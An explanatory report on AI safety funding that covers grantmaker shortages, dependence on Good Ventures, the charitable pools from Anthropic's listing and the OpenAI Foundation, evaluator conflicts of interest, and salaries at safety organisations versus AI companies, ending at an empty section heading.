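Mendel wrote in November 2025 that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for more than $140 million in 2025. The funder's later figures were slightly higher. Over the same period, the team grew from one investigator to three, and it thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team had been missing good projects for lack of staff, since otherwise the extra money would have gone to weaker ones.

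Several people who have done the job support this account. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving before joining Astralis, regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them properly. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when he hires one fewer person, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. He expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Mendel was the only candidate left when he got his offer.

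Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, but spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is right, each would handle an average of about $31 million to $62 million of the money expected from the main funders in 2026. Hazell's estimate rose to between 70 and 90 when it included team leaders, advisers and people in similar roles. That summer, Manifund said Coefficient Giving alone had 70 full-time staff on AI safety, presumably including many who don't investigate grants.

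The evidence that more grantmakers would do more good is much weaker than the evidence that they would give out more money. Mendel's team reported that its impact per dollar had held steady, but it was judging its own grants, most of which were too recent to have produced results. It published no measurements and no comparison with projects it had turned down. Mendel and Muehlhauser were also writing to attract job applicants. Hazell was moving to another grantmaker, and says that many of the best successes are too sensitive to describe. All three may be right, but outsiders can't check their claims.

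Factors other than staff numbers may also explain the rapid growth. The field had more researchers and more ideas by 2025, and Coefficient Giving had decided to spend more on technical safety, a decision that would have raised both hiring and grants. Procedures seem to have mattered too. In 2026, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, cut steps from its approvals and made far larger grants, which let each investigator move more money. One $30 million grant takes much less staff time than thirty grants of $1 million, so a shortage of staff probably holds back small and new projects more than total spending.

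The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as an SFF recommender, questioned the shortage in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. SFF moves millions of dollars to such groups using evaluators who work for a month or two. Alexander reasoned that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, SFF may be doing harm. For its 2026 round, SFF planned to use 12 recommenders and ended up recommending $63 million, or about $5 million per planned recommender.

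Muehlhauser answered that a good group may still need money because it wants funding from someone else, because its next project falls below the bar, or because Coefficient Giving funded it recently and has no time to look again. He also said that his new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and on finding founders for organisations that don't yet exist. This work takes far longer per dollar than answering applications, which is nearly all that SFF does, as far as he knows.

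This reply narrows the claim to a scarcity of people who can create good new projects. A donor who only wants to support a well-known group may not need them. People who create projects also need founders to work with, and Coefficient Giving says in its appeal *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

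The shortage is also partly a choice, because Coefficient Giving has been reluctant to lower its hiring standards much. It fears slow, widespread harm from poor grants, although Mendel concedes that it may have struck the wrong balance. Muehlhauser says that some of the jobs suit people straight out of university, but that he can hire only a limited number of them until he has more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that his examples of recent graduates had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

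### Dependence on Good Ventures

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often about 80% of an organisation's budget. He had just served as an SFF recommender and had seen which groups were short of money. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

- many think tanks that lean Republican
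- questions beyond making AI safe, such as whether digital minds can suffer
- the rationalist community, which tries to improve human reasoning and includes the forum LessWrong
- programmes for high school students

Many think tanks outside the United States also went without its money, because they didn't want to appear to be under American influence. Todd guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other groups to get funded in the SFF round.

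His claim that Good Ventures provides more than half the money probably still holds, though by a smaller margin. Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the money expected from the main funders in 2026, or 62% without the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain contribution. Some of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from other donors, who it says gave over $200 million through it in 2025 across all causes. But Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures alone to provide $1 billion for AI in 2026.

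The share understates how fast the alternatives are growing. Manifund estimates that the other main funders gave about $157 million in 2025 and will give about $850 million in 2026, or $600 million without the OpenAI Foundation. Longview and Macroscopic now fund work on digital minds. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, also supports SFF's 2026 round and Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka of LessWrong announced. This does not mean that Good Ventures itself has resumed funding the categories it dropped.

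No comparable new estimate exists of how much individual organisations depend on Coefficient Giving. Its recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI are so large that these groups may have become more dependent on it even as the field became less so. If Good Ventures changed its priorities again, they would have to replace tens of millions of dollars a year.

### Lobbying groups and research charities

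Some people who advise donors argue that research charities now have plenty of money but lobbying groups are still short of it, so they recommend that individuals give to 501(c)(4) organisations instead. US law supports part of this argument. A private foundation such as Good Ventures may not fund political campaigns, and it pays heavy taxes on any money it earmarks for lobbying. An individual who forgoes a tax deduction faces neither obstacle. Coefficient Giving can use its other partners to fund projects that involve lobbying, but these grants carry extra reporting duties.

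The source of the money also matters more in politics than in laboratory research, because a politician may dismiss a group over who funds it. Coefficient Giving says that right-leaning groups benefit from recognisably right-leaning funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Longview treated advocacy on US policy as an underfunded priority in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

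Critics from the advocacy side add that most grantmakers come from research and have little political experience, so they may find research easier to judge and more attractive to fund. This is plausible because the judgements are informal and involve people who often know each other. But it is hard to test without seeing the rejected proposals.

Not all research charities have enough money. Most of the groups on Alexander's list do research or training, and small projects have gained much less than large ones from the growth of 2026. An individual donor may well have an advantage in funding lobbying, but neither that advantage nor a lobbying group's shortage of money shows that the group deserves a donation. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted some past grants, including one for advocacy that provoked a political backlash.

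### Gifts two to five times as good

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that outside donors can usually do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, and it gave four reasons. Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects, policy groups need a wider range of funders, and independent donors can notice what Coefficient Giving has missed. The field was also short of money overall, with about a twentieth of what philanthropists spent on climate change.

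Some groups want no more than half their money to come from Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor lets them accept one more from Good Ventures. Good Ventures might otherwise have spent that second dollar on something nearly as good, in which case unlocking it adds little. The outside donor comes closer to doubling their gift if the money would have sat unspent because nobody had time to investigate.

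The estimate applies only to gifts that Coefficient Giving recommends to people who give at least $250,000 a year. The baseline is the least valuable spending that Good Ventures still accepts, so these gifts could be five times as good as that and still be no better than an average Good Ventures grant. Other funders have also greatly increased their giving since October 2025, which has probably filled some of the best funding gaps.

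A defender of central funding can reply that a common standard and expert judgement prevent waste. A funder that compares every project by the same standard can avoid paying for a weak project while a stronger one goes without. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving also has private information about many groups, which in some cases makes him doubt SFF's choices. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that when they find a project other funders have turned down, those funders may have had good reasons. The more separate funders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will fund a bad project.

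The argument is strongest when the central funder has examined the project. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of forum posts by Muehlhauser, one commenter argued that people could once infer from a group's failure to get Good Ventures' money that most of Open Philanthropy's staff thought other grants were better. That inference became unreliable when Good Ventures began to exclude whole categories, and it doesn't hold when a proposal is still waiting in a queue. Experts can also recognise a change late. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting such work. A reader of Muehlhauser's exchange with Alexander suggested that, as an easy improvement, Coefficient Giving could tell SFF why each shared applicant still lacked money.

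## Donations from the shares of AI companies

Good Ventures may soon no longer be the field's dominant donor. The founders and staff of AI companies own shares worth many times Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, and many of them say they will give much of that wealth away. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, but very little of the promised money has reached a working charity so far.

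### From equity to a grant

Suppose a company promises a new engineer 40,000 shares over four years. A quarter of them vest, or become the engineer's own, each year, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. A private company can let its staff sell shares through a tender offer, in which investors buy a limited amount of stock at a set price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a tender offer that Anthropic opened in February 2026, soon after a funding round valued the company at $380 billion. Current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares.

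After a stock market listing, anyone can buy the shares, but staff usually can't sell theirs until a lock-up ends. Existing holders agree to this wait so that a flood of shares doesn't push the price down. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18. Most other holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end on May 17, 2027, or sooner if the company has published its first-quarter results, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders must wait up to 365 days, though they can release some shares around halfway through. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

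Once the lock-up ends, the engineer can sell shares and donate the cash, or donate the shares themselves. Longterm Wiki explains the tax advantage of donating the shares. If they have risen a lot in value, the engineer owes capital gains tax on selling them, which leaves less to give. A charity can sell the shares without paying that tax, and the engineer can usually still deduct their value.

Many such gifts go to donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. The funds have no deadline for making grants, so an engineer who gives shares in May 2027 could fund a safety organisation that summer or in 2040.

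Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale held alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That money is for running the business and is separate from any donations from the company's shares.

### Four pots of money

News reports often fail to distinguish four pools of money that have different owners and rules. The Anthropic figures below use the listing price of $83 a share.

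| Pot | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each of the seven founders | Nothing in law |
| Employees' gifts and the company's match | $66 billion | Each employee | A gift is final once the shares are in a charitable account |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | The company's own public commitments |
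| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | The foundation's board | The law on charities |

The news site TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's listing could send $156 billion to charity at about $95 a share. That total includes the employees' gifts, the match and the Public Benefit Fund, but excludes the founders. By November 23 the share price had fallen to $87.64, which cut the estimate to $144 billion in less than a week.

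Anthropic says the fund and the earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). That would be about $300 billion at the listing price, but the three Anthropic pots in the table add up to $248 billion. TechCrunch may have underestimated employees' pledges, or Anthropic may also be counting shares that donors have already handed over.

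### The founders' pledges

All seven Anthropic founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. In its securities filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The value of the pledges depends heavily on the share price. Transformer put them at $37.8 billion in early 2026, using the February valuation and a Forbes estimate of each founder's stake. The $112 billion figure is about three times as large, although the founders had not increased their pledges.

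Anthropic's founders have less reason than many other founders to keep their shares for the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before listing, a company owned by the founders holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders and has no claim on profits. The founders can therefore give away nearly all their ordinary shares and keep those votes. However, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the majority of directors.

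People who study philanthropy disagree about how quickly the very rich give. David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that they tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, but he expects the sense of danger and promise around AI to make these donors give faster.

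The founders' interests suggest that AI safety will get some of the money, but not how much. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and another founder, Ben Mann, wrote in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a founder, have since distanced themselves from the movement. Effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury secretary.

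### Employees' gifts and the company match

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. Under plan documents filed with the S-1, the company adds three shares for each one an employee gives if the employee joined early enough, or one if they joined later. At the listing price, an early employee who gives 10,000 shares sends $3.32 million to charity, of which $830,000 is their own. The same gift from a newer employee comes to $1.66 million.

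The match applies to donations to any charitable cause. Longterm Wiki gives the example of an early employee who plans to give $500,000 to their old university and can direct $2 million there instead. This makes the programme attractive to people with no interest in AI safety, so a high participation rate is weak evidence of where the money will go.

Anthropic matches donations with shares rather than cash. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock at $95 a share and that the company would add about $53 billion. If so, roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the better rate, and Anthropic has to provide about 560 million shares, or 3% of the company. Other shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. According to Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, the company reported the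 charitable cost as a non-cash expense in figures for prospective investors.

Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which have no vote but generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. Two contracts filed with the S-1 may further limit charities' say in the company. They permanently give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

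There is little direct evidence on which causes Anthropic's employees favour. Transformer reports that nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. This shows that Anthropic has unusual ties to the movement, but 30 people are well under 1% of its staff. Many others may share the movement's views without going to conferences. The employees with the most stock also probably joined early, when the company was small and its stated purpose was AI safety.

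None of this charitable money can go to political candidates, because donor-advised funds belong to charities. Employees who want to support candidates must use their own money and get no match. By March 2026, employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who favour AI safety laws. Anthropic has also given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That money does not come from any of the four pots.

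### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so the shares stay under Anthropic's control until the fund spends them. This structure lets the fund make large grants to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending and says it will explain in the coming months how it will govern the fund.

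Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would put the first threshold at about $124.50 a share. At that price, the extra 2% would be worth about $45 billion.

Anthropic's public benefit fund will probably give little to outside safety organisations. Anthropic says much of its work for the public, including AI safety research, will continue inside the company, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists the fund's purposes as support for nonprofits, communities and research on AI's economic effects. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

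Anthropic's other recent commitments also aren't aimed at catastrophic risk. It has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. However, if even 5% of the fund went to outside safety work, that would be $3.5 billion, more than the 13 main funders are expected to give in 2025 and 2026 combined.

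### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake of about 26% in OpenAI, so the charitable use of this money doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board and is meant to hold the company to its mission.

The foundation has so far spent slowly compared with its wealth. The $1 billion it planned to give across all causes in 2026 is less than 1% of the value of its stake, and Manifund's uncertain estimate of $250 million for AI safety would be about 0.2%. The foundation could give much more if OpenAI goes public and its shares become easier to sell, but its board would decide how much of the increase goes to reducing severe risks.

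### A cautious estimate of yearly giving

A rough estimate of the new money for AI safety can leave out the Public Benefit Fund, which has other purposes, and the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund's totals already include. The founders' pledges, the employees' gifts and the match together come to about 2.15 billion Anthropic shares. The yearly amount is then:

*2.15 billion shares × share price × share of pledges kept × share for AI safety ÷ years of spending*

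The estimate uses a price of $60, more than a quarter below the listing price, partly because these donors and charities would be selling more than twice as many shares as Anthropic sold in its offering, which could lower the price. It assumes that half of the pledged shares reach charity, since the founders hold most of them and can change their minds. It also assumes that AI safety receives 15% of the money. Coefficient Giving, whose donors and staff have thought about AI risk for a decade, expected to commit about as much to GiveWell's global health programmes in 2026 as to AI, so a much higher share seems optimistic for a more mixed group. The estimate spreads the donors' spending over 15 years.

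At $60 each, the shares are worth $129 billion. Half of that is $64.5 billion, and 15% of that half is $9.7 billion. Spread over 15 years, this is about $645 million a year, slightly more than Manifund's total for the main funders in 2025 and about a third of the amount expected for 2026. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | Yearly money | High value | Yearly money | High ÷ low |
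|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $30 | $320 million | $120 | $1.29 billion | 4 |
| Share of pledges kept | 25% | $320 million | 90% | $1.16 billion | 3.6 |
| Share for AI safety | 5% | $215 million | 40% | $1.72 billion | 8 |
| Years of spending | 30 | $320 million | 10 | $970 million | 3 |

The estimate depends most on the fraction of donations that goes to AI safety, which is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it. But the ranges are matters of judgement, and if the share price could fall to $10, the price would matter more. The field would get $27 million a year with every assumption at its low value and $9.3 billion with every assumption at its high value. Several assumptions could turn out low together, because a crash in AI shares would reduce the value of each gift and might also persuade some founders to keep more for themselves.

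The estimate depends heavily on the seven founders. If they gave nothing and everything else stayed the same, it would fall to $240 million a year. Giving is also unlikely to be even from year to year. Little money can arrive before the lock-ups end in 2027, and the first grants may be small while donors decide what to support.

Other estimates are much higher. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The assumptions above imply $4.3 billion a year from Anthropic's founders and staff for all causes. Ransohoff's figure covers several companies and counts what people intend to give, while the $4.3 billion figure assumes that half the pledges are never fulfilled and that the rest takes 15 years to spend.

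The prospect of this money may give other donors a reason to give sooner. Jeff Kaufman, the former Google engineer, argued in December 2025 that if a charity is about to receive a great deal of money, donations to it are worth more before that money arrives. The argument is strongest for groups that need time to hire and prepare. It is weaker for groups that the new donors will probably ignore, since those groups will be just as short of money afterwards. Even $645 million a year would require more people to assess grants.

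Kaufman also pointed out that if AI shares collapse, future gifts will shrink, but charities can keep past gifts because the donors earned their shares legitimately. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund, by contrast, had to return money.

### Evaluators and donors with a stake in the company

The most serious worry about this money is that it could bias the groups that check AI companies' work. If METR took donations from Anthropic's staff, people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price would be funding judgements that could lower it. Even if donors made no threats, an evaluator could see that a harsh report might lose it next year's funding, and donors could favour groups whose conclusions they found reasonable.

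Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, recommends that big AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. It requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the February 2026 version and is married to Daniela Amodei, acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. A reviewer with no Anthropic stock could therefore still depend on donations from people who own it.

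Giving shares away reduces a donor's financial interest in the company, because employees can no longer profit from shares they have put in a donor-advised fund. But most donors will keep some stock, and many will keep their jobs. If the founders give away exactly 80% of their equity, they will still own shares worth $28 billion at the listing price. Charitable accounts that keep Anthropic stock also have more to give when the company does well. Selling the shares soon after receiving them would remove that link, but donors would still have ties to colleagues and friends at the company.

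Critics also expect the money to favour some opinions about AI over others. Transformer suspects that groups wanting AI development slowed or stopped, such as PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), will receive little. It expects more to go to evaluations, technical research and policy proposals that companies can accept. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Grantmakers turn down groups for many reasons, so a refusal alone can't establish the motive.

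Donors can reply that they sincerely think a pause is a bad idea. Karnofsky argues for getting companies to take more and more steps that reduce risk without slowing them down, and someone who agrees with him has good reason to support research that companies will use. Transformer also expects groups that oppose regulation to be left out, so the new money would not simply follow the industry's commercial interests. Sincere donors can still produce a narrow field, because people who think nobody should build more powerful AI are less likely to work at Anthropic and so to have its shares to give.

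Another reply is that different donors can pay for different work. Anthropic's staff could support training programmes and technical research, which would free other funders to pay for evaluators and for the company's critics. This requires the other funders to be independent of Anthropic, but they have close links to it. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson for him and Cari Tuna said that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but did not name the nonprofit. Coefficient Giving, which they founded, also hopes to advise new donors. If Anthropic's staff largely follow its advice, the field will have more money without many new opinions about how to spend it.

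Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a strong critic of effective altruism, trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises and would be glad to see them use the money to improve their own industry, which they understand well. He also thinks competition will be hard to resist without industry-wide rules, and that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Tax-funded institutes such as Britain's avoid this conflict of interest.

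METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and has received money from Longview, refuse personal donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR's refusal goes further than the policy it described to Transformer in March 2026, which ruled out money from AI companies, their executives and people METR works with directly on major decisions about risk, though METR said it was usually stricter in practice. Refusing protects a group's reputation as well as its judgement, since opponents could otherwise dismiss it as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders. However, the strictest evaluators may grow more slowly than groups with looser rules.

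Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees. Pooled funds are harder to write rules for, because an employee may give the money while a grantmaker chooses who receives it. An evaluator that wants to exclude employees' money would have to ask the funds that support it where their donations come from.

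## What safety organisations pay compared with AI companies

AI safety organisations can't match AI companies' pay, mainly because researchers at the companies usually also get equity, which may soon become a source of funding for safety organisations. Salaries alone can be similar. METR (2026) advertised a research job in March at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, almost the same range that OpenAI offers for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. But with equity included, most researchers at the leading AI companies earn roughly $1 million a year, and a few earn more than $30 million, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Some safety jobs pay $100,000 or less.

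### What tax returns show

Ryan Kidd of MATS compiled pay data from the Form 990s that AI safety and effective altruism nonprofits filed for 2019 to 2023, while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000. Groups of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs. Kidd suspected that differences in funding were the main reason, though inconsistent pay policies may also have contributed.

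The $178,000 figure describes leaders and well-paid specialists better than typical staff. Form 990 lists an organisation's officers, directors and key employees, plus up to five other employees who earn more than $100,000, starting with the best paid. If a charity paid its director $180,000, four researchers $120,000 each and five assistants $80,000 each, its form would list only the director and the researchers. Their median pay is $120,000, but the median for all ten staff is $100,000. At a large organisation, the form also leaves out many people who earn well over $100,000, because they aren't among the top five.

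Kidd thought the missing staff had little effect on the yearly medians, because the reported salaries seemed to follow a smooth curve that peaked well above $100,000. But that curve can't show how many people earn less than the cut-off. The returns report pay by calendar year, so someone who joined in July appears with half a year's salary. Kidd left out OpenAI's nonprofit, and the data probably miss the best-paid staff of Open Philanthropy, who worked for a separate company. IAPS operates under another charity's legal status and so has no return of its own, and British groups generally don't file these returns.

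Salaries have also risen steeply since then. An older METR advert that describes Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as recent offered $158,000 to $276,000. In November 2025, METR was offering a senior researcher $257,795 to $450,885. By March 2026, both ends of its range for researchers were about 80% higher than in the older advert, and its advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* gave the same range in August.

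Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, has also raised its pay. An earlier advert, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, offered a salary of £100,000 to £200,000. By September 2026, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, Apollo was offering a researcher in London £136,000 to £258,000. The jobs differ slightly, so some of the increase may reflect seniority. The most common level of pay in Kidd's data is now more than $100,000 below METR's minimum for a researcher.

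### Salaries in job adverts

The table below compares advertised salaries, with pounds converted at $1.30. The figures for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) come from its *Research Engineer* advert, for a job studying harms to society such as AI-assisted crime. The lowest-paid permanent job at a charity in the table, listed on ZipRecruiter at $100,000 to $150,000, is running workshops for AISST and MAIA, student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. The figure for the MATS fellowship is the monthly stipend multiplied by 12, although the programme lasts only 12 weeks.

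| Employer | Job | Yearly salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research on emerging risks | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | AI safety research | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Alignment research | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Research on safety in early training | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| METR | Research | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| METR | Infrastructure engineering | $286,000–$429,000 | No |
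| Apollo Research, San Francisco | Research on controlling AI | $204,000–$385,000 | Yes |
| Apollo Research, London | Research on controlling AI | $177,000–$335,000 | Yes |
| AISST and MAIA | Running workshops | $100,000–$150,000 | No |
| AISI, London | Research engineering | $85,000–$189,000 | No |
| MATS | Training fellowship | $77,000, plus housing and meals | No |

METR's salary range for researchers starts about $9,500 below OpenAI's range for alignment roles and ends about $3,000 above it. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and METR is open to paying exceptional researchers far more than the advertised range. But it can't always match AI companies, even on salary, since one of Anthropic's jobs pays up to $850,000.

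METR also pays well for work other than research. Its infrastructure engineers, who need at least eight years' experience, start at the same salary as its researchers. When METR had about 20 staff, its *Head of People* advert offered $275,000 to $315,000 to lead recruitment and staff policy, or $180,000 to $240,000 for someone less senior in a narrower role.

Few safety organisations could pay everyone at these rates. FAR.AI, for instance, has grants from Coefficient Giving worth about $13 million a year and plans to employ at least 30 researchers. Paying 30 people $400,000 each would cost $12 million, leaving about $1 million of the grant money for computing, offices, events and all other staff. Differences in funding could therefore plausibly explain the uneven pay that Kidd found.

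Charities have no owners, so they have no shares to give their staff. Apollo Research does offer equity, according to its *Careers at Apollo*, and is developing an AI security product. Its shares could become valuable if the product succeeds, but they are much harder to value than shares in a listed company such as Anthropic.

California law requires most employers to state a salary range in job adverts, but not the value of any equity, so adverts from AI companies often leave out more than half of what a researcher will earn. Comparing only the published ranges could make METR seem to pay as well as OpenAI.

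Trainees earn much less than permanent staff, although their pay is rising too. MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month in its autumn 2026 round, compared with $6,400 for the next round. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 a year, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed.

AI companies also compete for trainees. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide, lists the stipend for Anthropic's four-month fellowship as $3,850 a week. MATS pays the equivalent of $1,600 a week, but its free housing and meals make up part of the difference, especially in expensive cities like Berkeley and London.

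### Pay in government and universities

AISI pays its technical staff much more than the basic civil service rate. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", which staff receive as ordinary pay. At the lowest of the five levels, the base is £39,850 and the allowance adds at least £25,150. At the highest, the allowance makes up £70,395 of a £145,000 salary.

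AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into the employee's pension. At the top level this is worth about £21,600 a year, which brings the package to £166,600. Because the contribution doesn't apply to the allowance, it comes to only about 15% of the full salary at the top level and 15% to 18% at the bottom.

Apollo's London salaries are still higher, starting at £136,000, which is more than AISI pays at any level except the highest. Comparing AISI with Apollo is fairer than comparing it with METR, because pay and living costs are higher in California than in London. Apollo offers about 15% more in San Francisco than in London for the same research job, after currency conversion.

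Other publicly funded research jobs in Britain can pay much less. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,241 for a 12-month job developing scientific software, well below AISI's lowest level. But a permanent job in the Turing Institute's fundamental research department paid £96,000 to £115,000, near the middle of AISI's range.

University researchers early in their careers often earn even less. Epoch AI estimates that postdocs, who do research on temporary contracts after finishing a doctorate, earn about $50,000 a year. A postdoc hired at the bottom of METR's salary range would earn more than five times as much. Joining a safety organisation can therefore mean a large pay rise for an academic, even when the job pays much less than an AI company would offer.

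### Total compensation at AI companies

OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* (2026) advertises a salary of $295,000 to $445,000, plus "generous equity" and performance bonuses for eligible employees, but doesn't give the value of either. Epoch AI has estimated researchers' total pay.

Epoch AI based its estimates for ordinary researchers at the leading companies on figures for two grades of OpenAI researcher from the website Levels.fyi, and its estimates for the highest earners on news reports. Both estimates are rough, because the people who report their own pay to Levels.fyi may not be typical, and journalists are more likely to write about a $100 million offer, such as those Meta allegedly made to OpenAI researchers, than an ordinary one. Equity in a private company is also hard to value, because its price usually comes from the last deal with investors and may soon be out of date.

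The gap would disappear only if the estimate for ordinary researchers were far too high. Even if they earned $700,000 rather than $1 million, they would get almost $200,000 a year more than the top of METR's advertised range.

### Why a few researchers earn so much

A researcher who earns 30 times as much as a colleague is probably not 30 times as good. Epoch AI attributes much of the pay gap to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work can reach a very large market and an employer can't replace one excellent person with several good ones.

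ChatGPT has almost a billion users, who all rely on the same few models, so one good research idea can improve the product for everyone. Suppose a company has revenue of $30 billion a year, and hiring the best researcher instead of the second best would raise it by 1%. The better hire would then bring in an extra $300 million a year, even if the two researchers are almost equally able.

Pay varies less in jobs that serve one customer at a time. Epoch AI compared pay at the 90th percentile with median pay in several American occupations. Actors at the 90th percentile made 4.2 times the median for their occupation, but truck drivers made only 1.4 times theirs.

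AI companies can't easily replace an outstanding researcher with several very good ones, because limited computing power restricts how many large experiments they can run. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten at once. An outstanding researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two experiments.

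Competition between companies pushes pay up further. If a company believes that the winner of the race to build advanced AI could automate much of human work, even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a great deal to it. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Epoch AI found no good way to measure researchers' ability, so it couldn't tell how much each factor matters. It also acknowledges that companies may misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters.

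Hiring another outstanding researcher could be less valuable when there are already many, since they might all find the same ideas. Epoch AI still expects the superstar effect to grow as more people use AI and the best researchers direct large numbers of AI agents.

Safety organisations can't justify such pay in the same way, even if their best researchers are equally exceptional, because they earn little or nothing from the benefits of their work. A donor could choose to pay for exceptional talent anyway, but one $30 million pay package would use up most of the roughly $35 million a year that Redwood Research will receive from Coefficient Giving.

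The superstar effect also makes pay a poor guide to ability. Someone who earns $400,000 at METR may be nearly as good as someone who earns many times more at an AI company.

### Safety staff and their colleagues

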